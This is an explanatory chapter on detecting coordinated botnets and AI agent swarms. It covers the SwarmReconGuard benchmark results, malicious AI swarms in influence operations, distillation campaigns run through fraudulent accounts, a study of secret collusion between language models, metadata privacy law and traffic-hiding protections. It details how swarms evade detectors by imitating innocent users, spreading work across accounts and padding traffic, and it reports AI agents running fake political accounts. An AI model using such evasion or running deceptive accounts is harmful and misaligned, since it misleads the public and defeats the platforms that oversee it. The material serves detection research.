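No detector can find a difference that isn't in the data. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, state this limit in terms of total variation distance (TV), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let P(x) be the probability that coordinated traffic produces a record x, and Q(x) the probability that innocent traffic does. TV is half the sum of the differences:

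TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record. With equal priors, meaning that coordinated and innocent cases are equally common, the best possible detector picks whichever explanation gives the observed record the higher probability. Its accuracy is

½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ (1 + TV)

For instance, an analyst might know only whether an hour's traffic was quiet, moderate or heavy:

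| Traffic | Probability if innocent | Probability if coordinated | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50% | 30% | Innocent |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | Either |
| Heavy | 20% | 40% | Coordinated |

The total variation distance (TV) is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2), or 0.2, so the best accuracy is 60%. In the earlier calculation, the TV was 0.04 for one gap and 0.87 for 900 independent gaps. If the TV is zero, no detector can do better than guessing.

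The limit depends on what the observer records. In the website example, the TV is zero for a single account but almost 1 for all ten accounts together. Hiding a field, such as the page requested, can lower the TV but never raise it.

Attackers can only reach a TV of zero by behaving as innocent visitors would. The ten accounts would have to choose pages independently instead of dividing them up, which would leave about a third of the website unseen. The operator could make up for this with more accounts, but covering 99% of the pages with independent choices takes 44 accounts instead of ten. Real visitors prefer popular pages, so imitating them would take even more accounts.

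Tavakkoli and colleagues argue that when the traffic is identical, the service has to change something other than its detector. It can require stronger authorization, reveal less in each response, or accept that some information will leak.

### Eleven scenarios on a simulated city service

SwarmReconGuard, which Tavakkoli and colleagues published in October 2026, is a test environment for this kind of attack. It simulates a city government service, using fictional data, with three sources of information that an attacker might want to collect. Requests for ticket numbers reveal which tickets exist, a permit search gives the number of permits that begin with any two characters, and a diagnostic page reveals unnecessary technical details.

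Simple scripts control the identities that use the service. In four scenarios they behave harmlessly, and in seven they collect information for an attacker:

| Scenario | Kind | What the identities do |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crowd | Harmless | Request the same popular items repeatedly |
| Diagnostics | Harmless | Use the diagnostic page for legitimate reasons |
| Explorers | Harmless | Browse widely and independently |
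| Bulk work | Harmless | Process large batches of items |
| Independent reconnaissance | Known attack | Search the whole service without dividing the work |
| Coordinated swarm | Known attack | Divide the service among themselves to avoid duplicate requests |
| No diagnostics | Unseen attack | Divide the work but avoid the diagnostic page |
| Matched swarm | Unseen attack | Resemble innocent users individually while dividing the work |
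| Camouflaged swarm | Unseen attack | Mix in requests for popular items |
| Low and slow | Unseen attack | Add delays between requests |
| Mixed swarm | Unseen attack | Make up 20% of an otherwise harmless population |

In the harmless scenarios, some users visit the diagnostic page and others browse widely or send many requests, so none of these habits alone identifies an attack.

The researchers ran every scenario ten times at each population size (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 identities), for a total of 440 runs and 3,666,300 requests. Each identity made only three requests per run, so no single identity was conspicuous, even in the largest population.

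Tavakkoli and colleagues trained the detectors on separate runs of the harmless scenarios and the two known attacks. They then set each detector's alarm threshold using 299 more harmless runs, aiming for false alarms in about 1% of runs. The other five attacks appeared only in the final test.

### From 100% to 3%

The detectors score the traffic in windows of up to 64 requests. One detector, the Gaussian likelihood ratio, fits bell curves to features of harmless traffic and known attack traffic, then measures how much better a new window fits the attack curves than the harmless ones. It caught all 80 runs of the known attacks with no false alarms, but only 6 of the 200 runs (3%) of unseen attacks.

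| Detector | Known attacks found | Unseen attacks found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 93.75% | 7.5% | 0.625% |
| Gaussian likelihood ratio | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

The fixed formula is a weighted sum of six measurements, such as the share of requests that are new and how widely requests range over the service. Its designers chose the weights by hand, yet it also missed most of the unseen attacks. The attackers kept the same goal in all seven scenarios and changed only their method.

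The drop resembles how botnet classifiers have failed on botnets they had not trained on. Training on more kinds of attack might reduce it. In a separate analysis, the researchers trained a likelihood-ratio detector on all but one of the attacks and tested it on the one left out. It found 19.6% of the attack runs, but with a false-positive rate of 1.79%. The researchers had fewer harmless runs for setting the thresholds in this analysis, so they caution against comparing the two results directly.

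The false-positive rates come from 160 harmless runs, so a rate of 0.625% means one false alarm, and a detector that raised none could still have a true false-positive rate of nearly 2%.

### Accumulating evidence over many requests

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence from one window to the next:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Λₜ)

Here Λₜ is the evidence from window t, positive if the window looks more like an attack and negative if it looks harmless. If four windows score 0.5, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the running total is 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.3. A threshold of 1.2 would trigger an alarm at the fourth window, even though no single window scored above 0.6. BotSniffer's test combines evidence in a similar way, but CUSUM resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long harmless period can't cancel out the start of an attack.

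The fairest comparison for CUSUM is a detector that uses the same evidence one window at a time, without accumulating it. That detector found 21.1% of all attack runs with one false alarm, while CUSUM found 36.1% with two. With CUSUM, attackers had seen an average of 4.9% of the service's items by the time of the alarm, or by the end of the run if there was no alarm, compared with 6.0% with the other detector.

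Hybrid CUSUM accumulates an average of three kinds of evidence and subtracts a fixed 0.5 in each window, which stops small chance excesses from building up. It did best with the largest populations:

| Identities | Requests per run | Attacks found by CUSUM | Attacks found by hybrid CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 300 | 53% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 34% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 57% | 86% |

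With 10,000 identities, hybrid CUSUM raised no false alarms in 40 harmless runs. This fits the idea that weak evidence adds up, but more requests don't always help. CUSUM found fewer attacks with 1,000 identities than with 100, possibly because totals from harmless traffic also climb higher in long runs. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms in those runs may be too high for attacks to reach in short ones. Collecting the extra evidence also took time, and hybrid CUSUM's median delay when it detected an attack was 36 seconds, compared with about one second for CUSUM.

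Attacks made up 64% of the test runs. If they made up one run in 1,000, CUSUM's precision would fall from 98% to about 3%.

### Why the graph evidence made detection worse

The hybrid detector used three kinds of evidence, one of which came from a graph linking identities to the parts of the service they used. From this graph, it measured, for example, whether identities specialised in different parts and how evenly they covered the service. An attack that divides the work among identities should look unusual on both measures.

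The graph evidence made the detector worse. Without accumulation, the full hybrid found 8.2% of all attack runs with no false alarms. After the researchers removed the graph evidence, it found 28.9% with one false alarm. AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.84, so the choice of threshold alone doesn't explain the improvement. Most of the additional detections were of known attacks, and the detector without graph evidence still found only 6% of the unseen ones.

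Tavakkoli and colleagues conclude that their graph measurements did not hold up against the more difficult harmless scenarios. This result is weak evidence about graphs of direct contact between machines, such as those BotGrep used, because each identity in their study made three requests and so had at most three edges, none of which joined two identities.

### What an encrypted view would leave out

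The SwarmReconGuard detectors work at the service's gateway, where they can read which item each identity requested. At least five of the six measurements in the fixed formula depend on that information, which encryption would hide from an internet provider. Message sizes, which help reveal an agent's task, might also reveal some of the requested items, but the experiment didn't test this.

Total load barely distinguished attacks from harmless use. With 10,000 identities, a measure of the service's slowest responses differed by only about 1.3% between the two. An observer who watched only for signs of overload would have no reason to suspect reconnaissance.

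The identities were also scripts, not language models, because the researchers wanted full control over their behaviour. The results therefore show how hard it is to detect a distributed search, but not how AI agents would carry one out. Agents might adapt when a request fails, or leave traces of the model they share. The tests used only one service, and the detectors were given the start and end of each run. On a real service, traffic is continuous and an attack can start at any time.

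### Swarms that vary their tone and content

On social media, an operator may want accounts that promote the same idea to appear independent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how AI agents could make this easier. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

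Older campaigns relied on repetition, manual schedules and rigid scripts. Platforms can find these campaigns by looking for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. In a swarm of agents, each account could have its own slang, interests and posting rhythm. The agents could respond to local events on their own and synchronise with a central system only occasionally.

A language model can play thousands of different characters, so accounts run by the same operator on the same software may have little visible behaviour in common. This undermines the argument behind BotMiner, that bots running the same program produce similar traffic. But the accounts still share a goal, and a campaign usually has to concentrate on certain people, posts or topics to have an effect.

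An operator with enough accounts can weaken even this evidence by spreading the activity across them. In the first campaign below, 50 accounts each promote the same ten posts. In the second, 250 accounts each promote two of the ten, chosen at random.

| | 50 accounts, ten posts each | 250 accounts, two posts each |
|---|---|---|
| Average promotions per post | 50 | 50 |
| Average targets shared by two accounts | 10 | 0.4 |
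| Pairs of accounts | 1,225 | 31,125 |
| Shared targets summed over all pairs | 12,250 | About 12,450 |

Both campaigns give each post the same boost, but two accounts in the second usually share no target. A detector such as SynchroTrap, which links pairs of accounts above a similarity threshold, would probably miss the second campaign. The total overlap is almost unchanged, so a test of the whole group could still detect the campaign. But that test needs a way to pick out the 250 accounts, and any ten popular posts also share supporters. AI agents help the attacker mainly by making the extra 200 accounts cheap to run.

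Innocent groups make detection harder. Schroeder and colleagues point out that real grassroots movements also act in sudden bursts, and that attackers could train swarms to imitate their statistical patterns. A closer imitation would reduce the total variation distance (TV) between the swarm's traffic and the movement's. False alarms would also harm people, because an accusation of being a bot could be used to discredit real critics.

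Schroeder and colleagues therefore see detection as a way to make attacks more expensive, not as a complete defence. They recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms and strengthening the evidence of who is behind an account. They argue from earlier research and report no experiment that tests a detector against a swarm, so their paper doesn't show how much detection rates would fall.

### Logs from the agents' own computers

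A company that runs AI agents can monitor them much more closely than an outside service can. Tavakkoli and colleagues describe ALTEDA, a system that detects threats from groups of language model agents and attributes those threats to their source. It combines synchronised application, network and system logs and doesn't read the agents' prompts or replies.

Combining logs can reveal connections between events that no single log shows. An application log might record one agent passing a task to another, a system log might record the second agent opening a file, and a network log might record that agent then sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar server. If the logs' clocks are synchronised, an analyst can put the three events in order without reading what the agents wrote. The service that received the data would have a record only of the upload.

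This approach suits a company that wants to supervise its own agents, or one whose computers an attacker has taken over. It doesn't help a service whose attackers run their agents elsewhere.

Even with access to the agents, a detector may miss new forms of coordination. Tavakkoli and colleagues cite NARCBench, a study that looked for secret collusion in the internal activity of language models. Its detectors also did markedly worse in scenarios with a different structure.

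### Account clusters that companies have reported

AI providers and social media platforms regularly publish cases of coordinated accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. These cases show which signals investigators use in practice, although companies usually describe the signals only in general terms.

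Some of the largest cases involve distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 each. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for careful data analysis would be unremarkable from one customer, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

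Other cases involve covert political campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) links two clusters of accounts on the social network X. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* covers a separate OpenAI investigation into accounts tied to the pro-Kremlin network Rybar. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes an Iranian operation that invented Western journalists.

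| Case | Structural signals | Other account records | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's accounts (Anthropic) | Synchronised traffic, related internet addresses | Shared payment methods, request metadata | Repeated requests for step-by-step reasoning |
| Two clusters on X (OpenAI) | Reposts between clusters, quoting the same post within hours | Creation in late 2025, few or no followers | Similar claims about stolen ChatGPT data within one cluster |
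| Rybar (Dagens) | None reported | None reported | Exact matches between ChatGPT's output and published comments |
| Invented journalists (CNA) | None reported | Accounts located in Iran | Articles under false names |

The X case depends most on structure. One of the two clusters had posted text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI could match to its own records. The other apparently had not posted any such text, so OpenAI linked it to the first through the accounts' interactions. Accounts from both clusters had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. Unrelated accounts could easily do that, but OpenAI found that every account quoting the post appeared to be inauthentic. X had also suspended the accounts independently.

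The operators expected this kind of analysis. In another campaign in the same report, they wrote work reports about creating backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activities separate so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. Anthropic found that Moonshot's use of several types of account made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

### Six requests a day

A later Anthropic case comes closest to a group whose members each look harmless. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, and many of the requests were presumably ordinary questions.

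Each account would have sent about 56 requests in the ten days. If coordination shifted some independent measurement of each request by 0.1 standard deviations, a provider could detect it with 65% accuracy from one account's records and 93% accuracy from the combined records of 16 accounts. The provider would still have to work out which accounts to combine. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to the same proxy network, then tries to attribute the network to an organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. It doesn't say which signals it used to find these 5,380 accounts.

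An internet provider would have much less information, because Claude has so many users that traffic converging on Anthropic would be weak evidence of coordination. Only Anthropic and its business partners have records of payment details and account names.

Identifying who runs a group is also harder than finding the group. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. This was good evidence of a common user, because unrelated customers wouldn't all switch at once. But a proxy service also sent requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi through some of the accounts, so it would have been wrong to attribute each pool to a single operator.

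Anthropic made these attributions with high confidence, but it hasn't published the underlying records or said how many innocent clusters its methods flag. The cases show that structural signals can help uncover real operations, but not how reliable those signals are.

### AI agents that run the accounts themselves

In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns in which AI agents did nearly all the work. Hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts, according to the story as carried by The Indian Express, *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts in the Iranian campaign. News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the campaigns were relatively crude, so their discovery doesn't show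 that platforms could find a more careful network.

The Israeli company IntelEye ran a group with more varied content. ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב* reports that the company bought about 10,000 accounts and had AI agents operate about 1,000 of them during debates over Israel's elections. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, so political message alone would not have linked them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said its automated systems had removed most of the accounts, but ynet doesn't say what those systems detected. IntelEye's co-founder described the activity as defensive research and said the model had chosen the topics and written the posts.

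X disclosed even less about a group of roughly 200,000 accounts it announced in August 2026. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that about 200 of them had posted about the energy use of AI data centres, and that X didn't explain what the rest were doing. The public link to an earlier campaign comes from shared content. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* points out that some of the pictures also appear in OpenAI's June report.

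A platform can record how a campaign's accounts interact once they start posting, but an AI provider may notice the preparations earlier. In a statement that WDBO quotes, Anthropic said "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built." When operators download a model and run it on their own computers, as they did in the Iranian and Chinese campaigns, no AI provider has a record of the agents' requests, and the platforms have to find the group from the accounts' activity.

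## Privacy, and protections that hide who talks to whom

A platform can look for coordinated accounts in its own records, but an internet provider that searches for botnets has to record the contacts of all its customers. Officials often defend such records by pointing out that nobody reads the messages. In the debate over the US National Security Agency's collection of phone records, President Obama stressed that the agency was not looking at content, and Senator Feinstein called the records "just metadata" (Mutchler, 2014, *MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata*).

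*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* calls this defence the appeal to metadata and considers it at least partly flawed. The argument needs three premises:

1. A record of someone's contacts reveals less than their messages do.
2. The record doesn't identify anyone as long as it contains only numbers or addresses.
3. A search affects few people apart from the suspects.

### An illness, a source and a pending deal

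Phone records provide the best evidence on the first premise. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, studied more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from over 800 volunteers. One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. According to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), the researchers inferred that this person probably had an irregular heartbeat. Few people have a reason to make all three calls, but someone arranging care for a parent would leave the same record. This example comes from a small selection of the volunteers, so it shows that such inferences are possible but not how often they are right.

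A contact record can also expose a journalist's source. Suppose a newspaper publishes a company document that 30 employees could open, and the company's gateway shows that one of them uploaded a file to the newspaper the evening before. The employer has a suspect without reading anything, but that person may well be innocent. If each of the 29 other employees had a 1% chance of uploading something to the newspaper that week for another reason, there would be a 25% chance that at least one did.

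Dangol gives the example of a lookup for an AI agent that screens customers against sanctions lists, followed by calls to payment and contract-review agents. This sequence suggests that someone is preparing a cross-border transaction. The directory where agents look each other up would have the names of these services, while an observer on the network might have to infer them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a person's repeated use of a diagnostic agent could also reveal an illness.

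The first premise is therefore reasonable for one conversation, since a call to a cardiologist doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It is much weaker for months of contacts. In 2020, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that profiles drawn from traffic and location data are no less sensitive than the content of messages.

The second premise is even weaker. PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think* reports that the Stanford researchers identified 82% of the people behind the phone numbers they checked, using 70 minutes of Google searches and a public records service that cost $19.95. Removing the numbers may not prevent identification. *openPDS* notes that four approximate places and times can be enough to pick out one person in location data on millions of people.

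As for the third premise, US intelligence analysts could examine everyone within two hops of a suspect's phone, meaning the suspect's contacts and their contacts. The Stanford researchers estimated that this could cover about 25,000 people, which is roughly the total if everyone has 158 contacts and none overlap. On the same assumption, the three hops that the rules previously allowed would reach almost four million.

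### Lawful users in the same record

Some steps that make botnet detection more accurate also focus it on private contacts. Coskun and colleagues' search for shared contacts, for example, excludes popular addresses. If two employees had visited the website of a small clinic or a union organiser, the search could keep that address and link their computers in the graph.

Agents leave the same kind of record. If one company's purchasing agents contact the same small supplier every morning, their traffic converges on one point at regular intervals, and a competitor who saw it could identify the supplier.

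### The case for monitoring

Defenders of traffic monitoring can accept all of this and still argue that monitoring is milder than reading messages. A provider that can find bots without decryption has less reason to demand access to messages. GSMA's *The Proposed European ePrivacy Regulation* (2018), a paper from the mobile industry, argues that not all metadata is sensitive in itself and calls for assessing the risk to users case by case. Counting a router's connections to a known control server does pose much less risk than mapping a customer's friends.

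Aggregation lowers the risk further, because a provider could publish the number of customers that contact a server without revealing their addresses. But counts can't show which customers are infected or which ones share contacts, so the provider would still have to keep the detailed records for a while.

Keeping records only briefly is a better compromise, because bots contact their servers far more often than most people contact a clinic. A bot that checks in every five minutes appears 288 times in a single day's records. A patient who calls a cardiologist, a drugstore and a device hotline once each in a month will seldom make all three calls on the same day. A provider that deletes its records daily could still find the bot but would usually be unable to connect the patient's calls. However, it would miss bots that check in at long intervals, and investigators who discovered a botnet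 months later would have no history to search.

Keeping records only briefly doesn't remove the privacy risk. In Stanford CISAC's *NSA phone records yield private medical, financial and legal data*, Mayer called phone records sensitive "even over a small sample and short time window". A government can also lengthen the retention period later, as Germany's plans show.

### Traffic records in European and US law

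EU law protects contact records as well as message content. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/58/EC* (2002) defines traffic data as data processed to convey a communication or to bill for it, which covers a public provider's flow records. Member states must prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing messages or traffic data without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. Providers must erase or anonymise traffic data when they no longer need it for transmission, with exceptions for purposes such as billing.

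The directive requires providers to protect their services, and the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, recognises network security as a legitimate interest. The GDPR's examples, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, include stopping malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. A provider can therefore have a lawful reason to look for bots, but it may use only the data needed for that purpose.

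German guidance likewise ties retention to a purpose. The *Leitfaden des BfDI und der BNetzA für eine datenschutzgerechte Speicherung von Verkehrsdaten* (2012), from the country's data protection commissioner and network regulator, lists retention periods for each service and use. For billing phone calls, the law allowed up to six months after the bill, and the guide generally recommended three.

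In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) barred national laws that make providers keep everyone's traffic and location data, except in the face of serious threats to national security, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU rules bulk data collection by EU national agencies illegal*. In 2024 the court partly relaxed its approach and allowed authorities fighting online piracy to identify the person behind an internet address, as eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* explains.

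German internet providers keep customers' IP addresses for a few days at most, according to a draft law from the justice ministry (BMJV). In April 2026 the German government proposed requiring them to store the addresses so that investigators can identify subscribers (Bundesregierung, 2026). The proposal would also let authorities order a provider to preserve traffic data. A preservation order intrudes on fewer people than general storage, but it can't recover records the provider has already deleted.

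In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches. Courts had long held that it generally doesn't protect records people share with a company. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phones near a robbed credit union. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google, even if that history covers only a short period.

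*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) identifies two questions from the decision: how sensitive the data is, and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to use it. Flow records can be very sensitive, and few customers want their provider to study them. But the provider needs the addresses to deliver the traffic, much as a phone company needs the number a caller dials, and the court distinguished location data from "telephone numbers and bank records". The court didn't decide how the Constitution treats flow records. The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a private company from examining traffic on its own network.

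### Hiding different parts of the record

Users can also protect themselves technically. Dangol examines three protections for traffic between agents, each of which hides a different part of the record:

| Protection | Hidden | Still visible |
|---|---|---|
| A new identifier for each interaction | Which interactions involve the same agent | Sizes, times, directions and number of messages |
| Uniform message sizes and timing | The length of each message and the pauses between messages | Identifiers, directions and number of messages |
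| Constant cover traffic | How many real messages the agents exchange, and when | Identifiers, unless they change too |

The software pads short messages with meaningless data and splits long ones into fixed-size cells. With 1,000-byte cells, requests of 300 and 900 bytes look the same, but a 20,000-byte document still takes 20 cells. Cover traffic hides this difference by sending cells at a constant rate, using dummy cells when there is no real data to send.

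Hiding only one part of the record achieves little because the other parts reveal much of the same information. In one test, Dangol gave a classifier one kind of information at a time to identify which of six types of artificial workflow was running. It was right 100% of the time using identifiers, 84% using timing, 68% using message volume and 45% using the order and number of messages, compared with 17% for guessing.

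Dangol also applied the first two protections to recorded workflows of real agents, where guessing would be right 11% of the time. The capture ratio again measures how much an observer gains by choosing which workflows to interfere with.

| Protection | Workflow class recognised | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.63 |
| New identifiers | About 67% | 0.61 |
| Uniform sizes and timing | About 47% | 0.50 |
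| Both | No better than guessing | About 0 |

New identifiers alone made almost no difference, partly because one central program coordinated all the agents, so the original identifiers revealed little. The test also counted each streamed reply as a single message. In the more detailed recordings below, the number of messages revealed the workflow even with both protections.

### The cost in delay and bandwidth

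Dangol next measured delay using artificial workflows whose message sizes and times came from real connections. One set of connections used Tor, which passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay knows both ends. Another used Nym, a mix network whose relays also delay and reorder packets and add cover traffic. Guessing would again be right 17% of the time.

| Connection | Workflow type recognised | With new identifiers | Time per workflow |
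|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted web connection | 99% | 92% | 0.26 seconds |
| Tor | 98% | 65% | 5.89 seconds |
| Nym | 97% | 73% | 8.26 seconds |
| Uniform sizes and timing | 100% | 32% | 1.62 seconds |

An agent that ran 20 such workflows one after another would need about 5 seconds over an ordinary connection and 165 seconds over Nym.

Dangol's observer sat at the edge of the network, where the agents' software sends and receives messages, and tried to recognise the task. Tor and Nym don't change the messages at that point, so these figures don't show that they fail to hide who is talking to whom. Dangol judges Nym's protection against an observer inside the network to be strong, but did not measure it.

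The cost in bandwidth depends on how much of the pattern the protection removes. For these results, the classifier had trained on protected traffic, as a determined observer would:

| Protection | Workflow type recognised | Data sent, compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1 times |
| Rounding sizes up to a few standard lengths | 99% | 1.5 times |
| Bursts of dummy messages | 98% | 1.2 times |
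| Uniform sizes and timing, new identifiers | 37% | 4.9 times |
| Constant cover traffic | 23% | 16.2 times |
| Constant cover traffic, new identifiers | 17% | 16.2 times |

The low-overhead measures gave almost no protection, and only the last combination reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard that separates a request from its sender's address, gave partial protection. The classifier was still right 65% of the time because the standard doesn't disguise the size or timing of traffic.

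Protection also depends on how many of the parties that agents contact adopt it. When a quarter of them used uniform sizes, uniform timing and new identifiers, the classifier's accuracy didn't fall, because a partly protected workflow has its own distinctive pattern. The classifier was still 91% accurate when half of them adopted these protections, and 79% accurate when three quarters did.

### What wider protection would do to detection

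The same measures would weaken most methods of finding botnets. Identifiers that change, or relays that conceal them, would obscure the star-shaped patterns of connections around control servers, the links between peers and the contacts that bots share. Uniform messages would remove the length patterns that CoCoSpot uses and much of the similarity that BotMiner uses. Cover traffic would hide the regular timing of check-ins. If all three measures together made harmful and harmless traffic identical, no detector using only that traffic could do better than guessing.

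The extra traffic from padding is likely to limit lawful use more than criminal use. Someone who streams 3 gigabytes of video in an evening would need about 49 gigabytes with Dangol's heaviest protection. A bot that exchanges 1,840 bytes every five minutes, as computer A did with server X, uses about 530 kilobytes a day. Sixteen times as much is under 9 megabytes, which would go unnoticed on most home connections. The exact multiple would differ for a bot, but a quiet control channel can clearly be padded by a much larger multiple than a video call.

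A botnet's operator can't easily create a crowd of lawful users for the bots to hide among. If hardly anyone else in an office sends a constant stream of equal-sized cells, that stream is itself a reason to investigate. The protection works better for both lawful users and bots as more lawful users adopt it. With wide adoption, victims would still see floods and spam, but defenders would rely more on such signs of attack and would find it harder to detect a botnet before it acts.

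### Agents that identify themselves

Services would need less traffic analysis if agents identified themselves. The A2A protocol already supports this through each agent's public description, which states how callers must prove their identity, for example with a certificate or a login. If every request came with the verified name of its operator, a service could add up one operator's requests across thousands of accounts without guessing which accounts belong together.

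An operator with something to hide can evade identification by using stolen accounts or registering under many names. Identification works only if services restrict callers who don't identify themselves, which would also shut out lawful users who want to stay anonymous. Honest agents would leave a new record of their contacts at every service they use. Dangol points out that a central registry that scored agents by monitoring all their interactions would amount to surveillance of the whole communication graph.

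Dangol suggests credentials that reveal less. An agent could present a token that proves what it may do without revealing who it is, or a signed statement that confirms it has completed a certain number of tasks but doesn't name the clients. Two agents could also build trust from their own past dealings. Dangol has not yet built this kind of authorisation into the tested system.

Anonymous tokens bring back the grouping problem, because a service can't tell whether ten tokens belong to ten operators or to one. The issuer could limit how many each operator gets, but it would then have to verify who the operators are. A criminal who takes over a lawful agent would also get its tokens.

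### Limits that a service sets itself

A service can also limit what callers can do, whoever they are. In the earlier example, ten accounts divided a website's 1,000 pages among themselves. If the website allowed each account only 20 pages, the operator would need 50 accounts. This makes the attack harder without requiring the website to record who contacts whom.

Attackers can often get more accounts cheaply, however. Moonshot's accounts sent Claude fewer than six requests a day on average, and a cap low enough to stop them would make the service useless to ordinary customers. A cap on each internet address would be harder to evade but could lock out hundreds of people who share an address. The service could instead cap total sensitive requests from all callers, which would limit the leak even if attackers imitated ordinary users perfectly. But an attacker could then use up the allowance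 and block everyone else.

A service can avoid some of these problems by giving less detailed answers. The simulated city service in SwarmReconGuard returned the exact number of permits that began with any two characters. It could instead return only whether there were more than ten, and each request would reveal less no matter who sent it. Builders and researchers who need the exact figures would have to apply for access, and the service would again have to check who they were.

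Neither identification nor service limits would help the owner of an infected router, because the router takes its orders from a server that the criminals run. An internet provider could reduce the intrusion on customers' privacy by starting with machines that others have reported for attacks and examining only their contacts, as Karasaridis and colleagues did. It would not need to examine most customers' records, but it would miss botnets that haven't attacked anyone yet.
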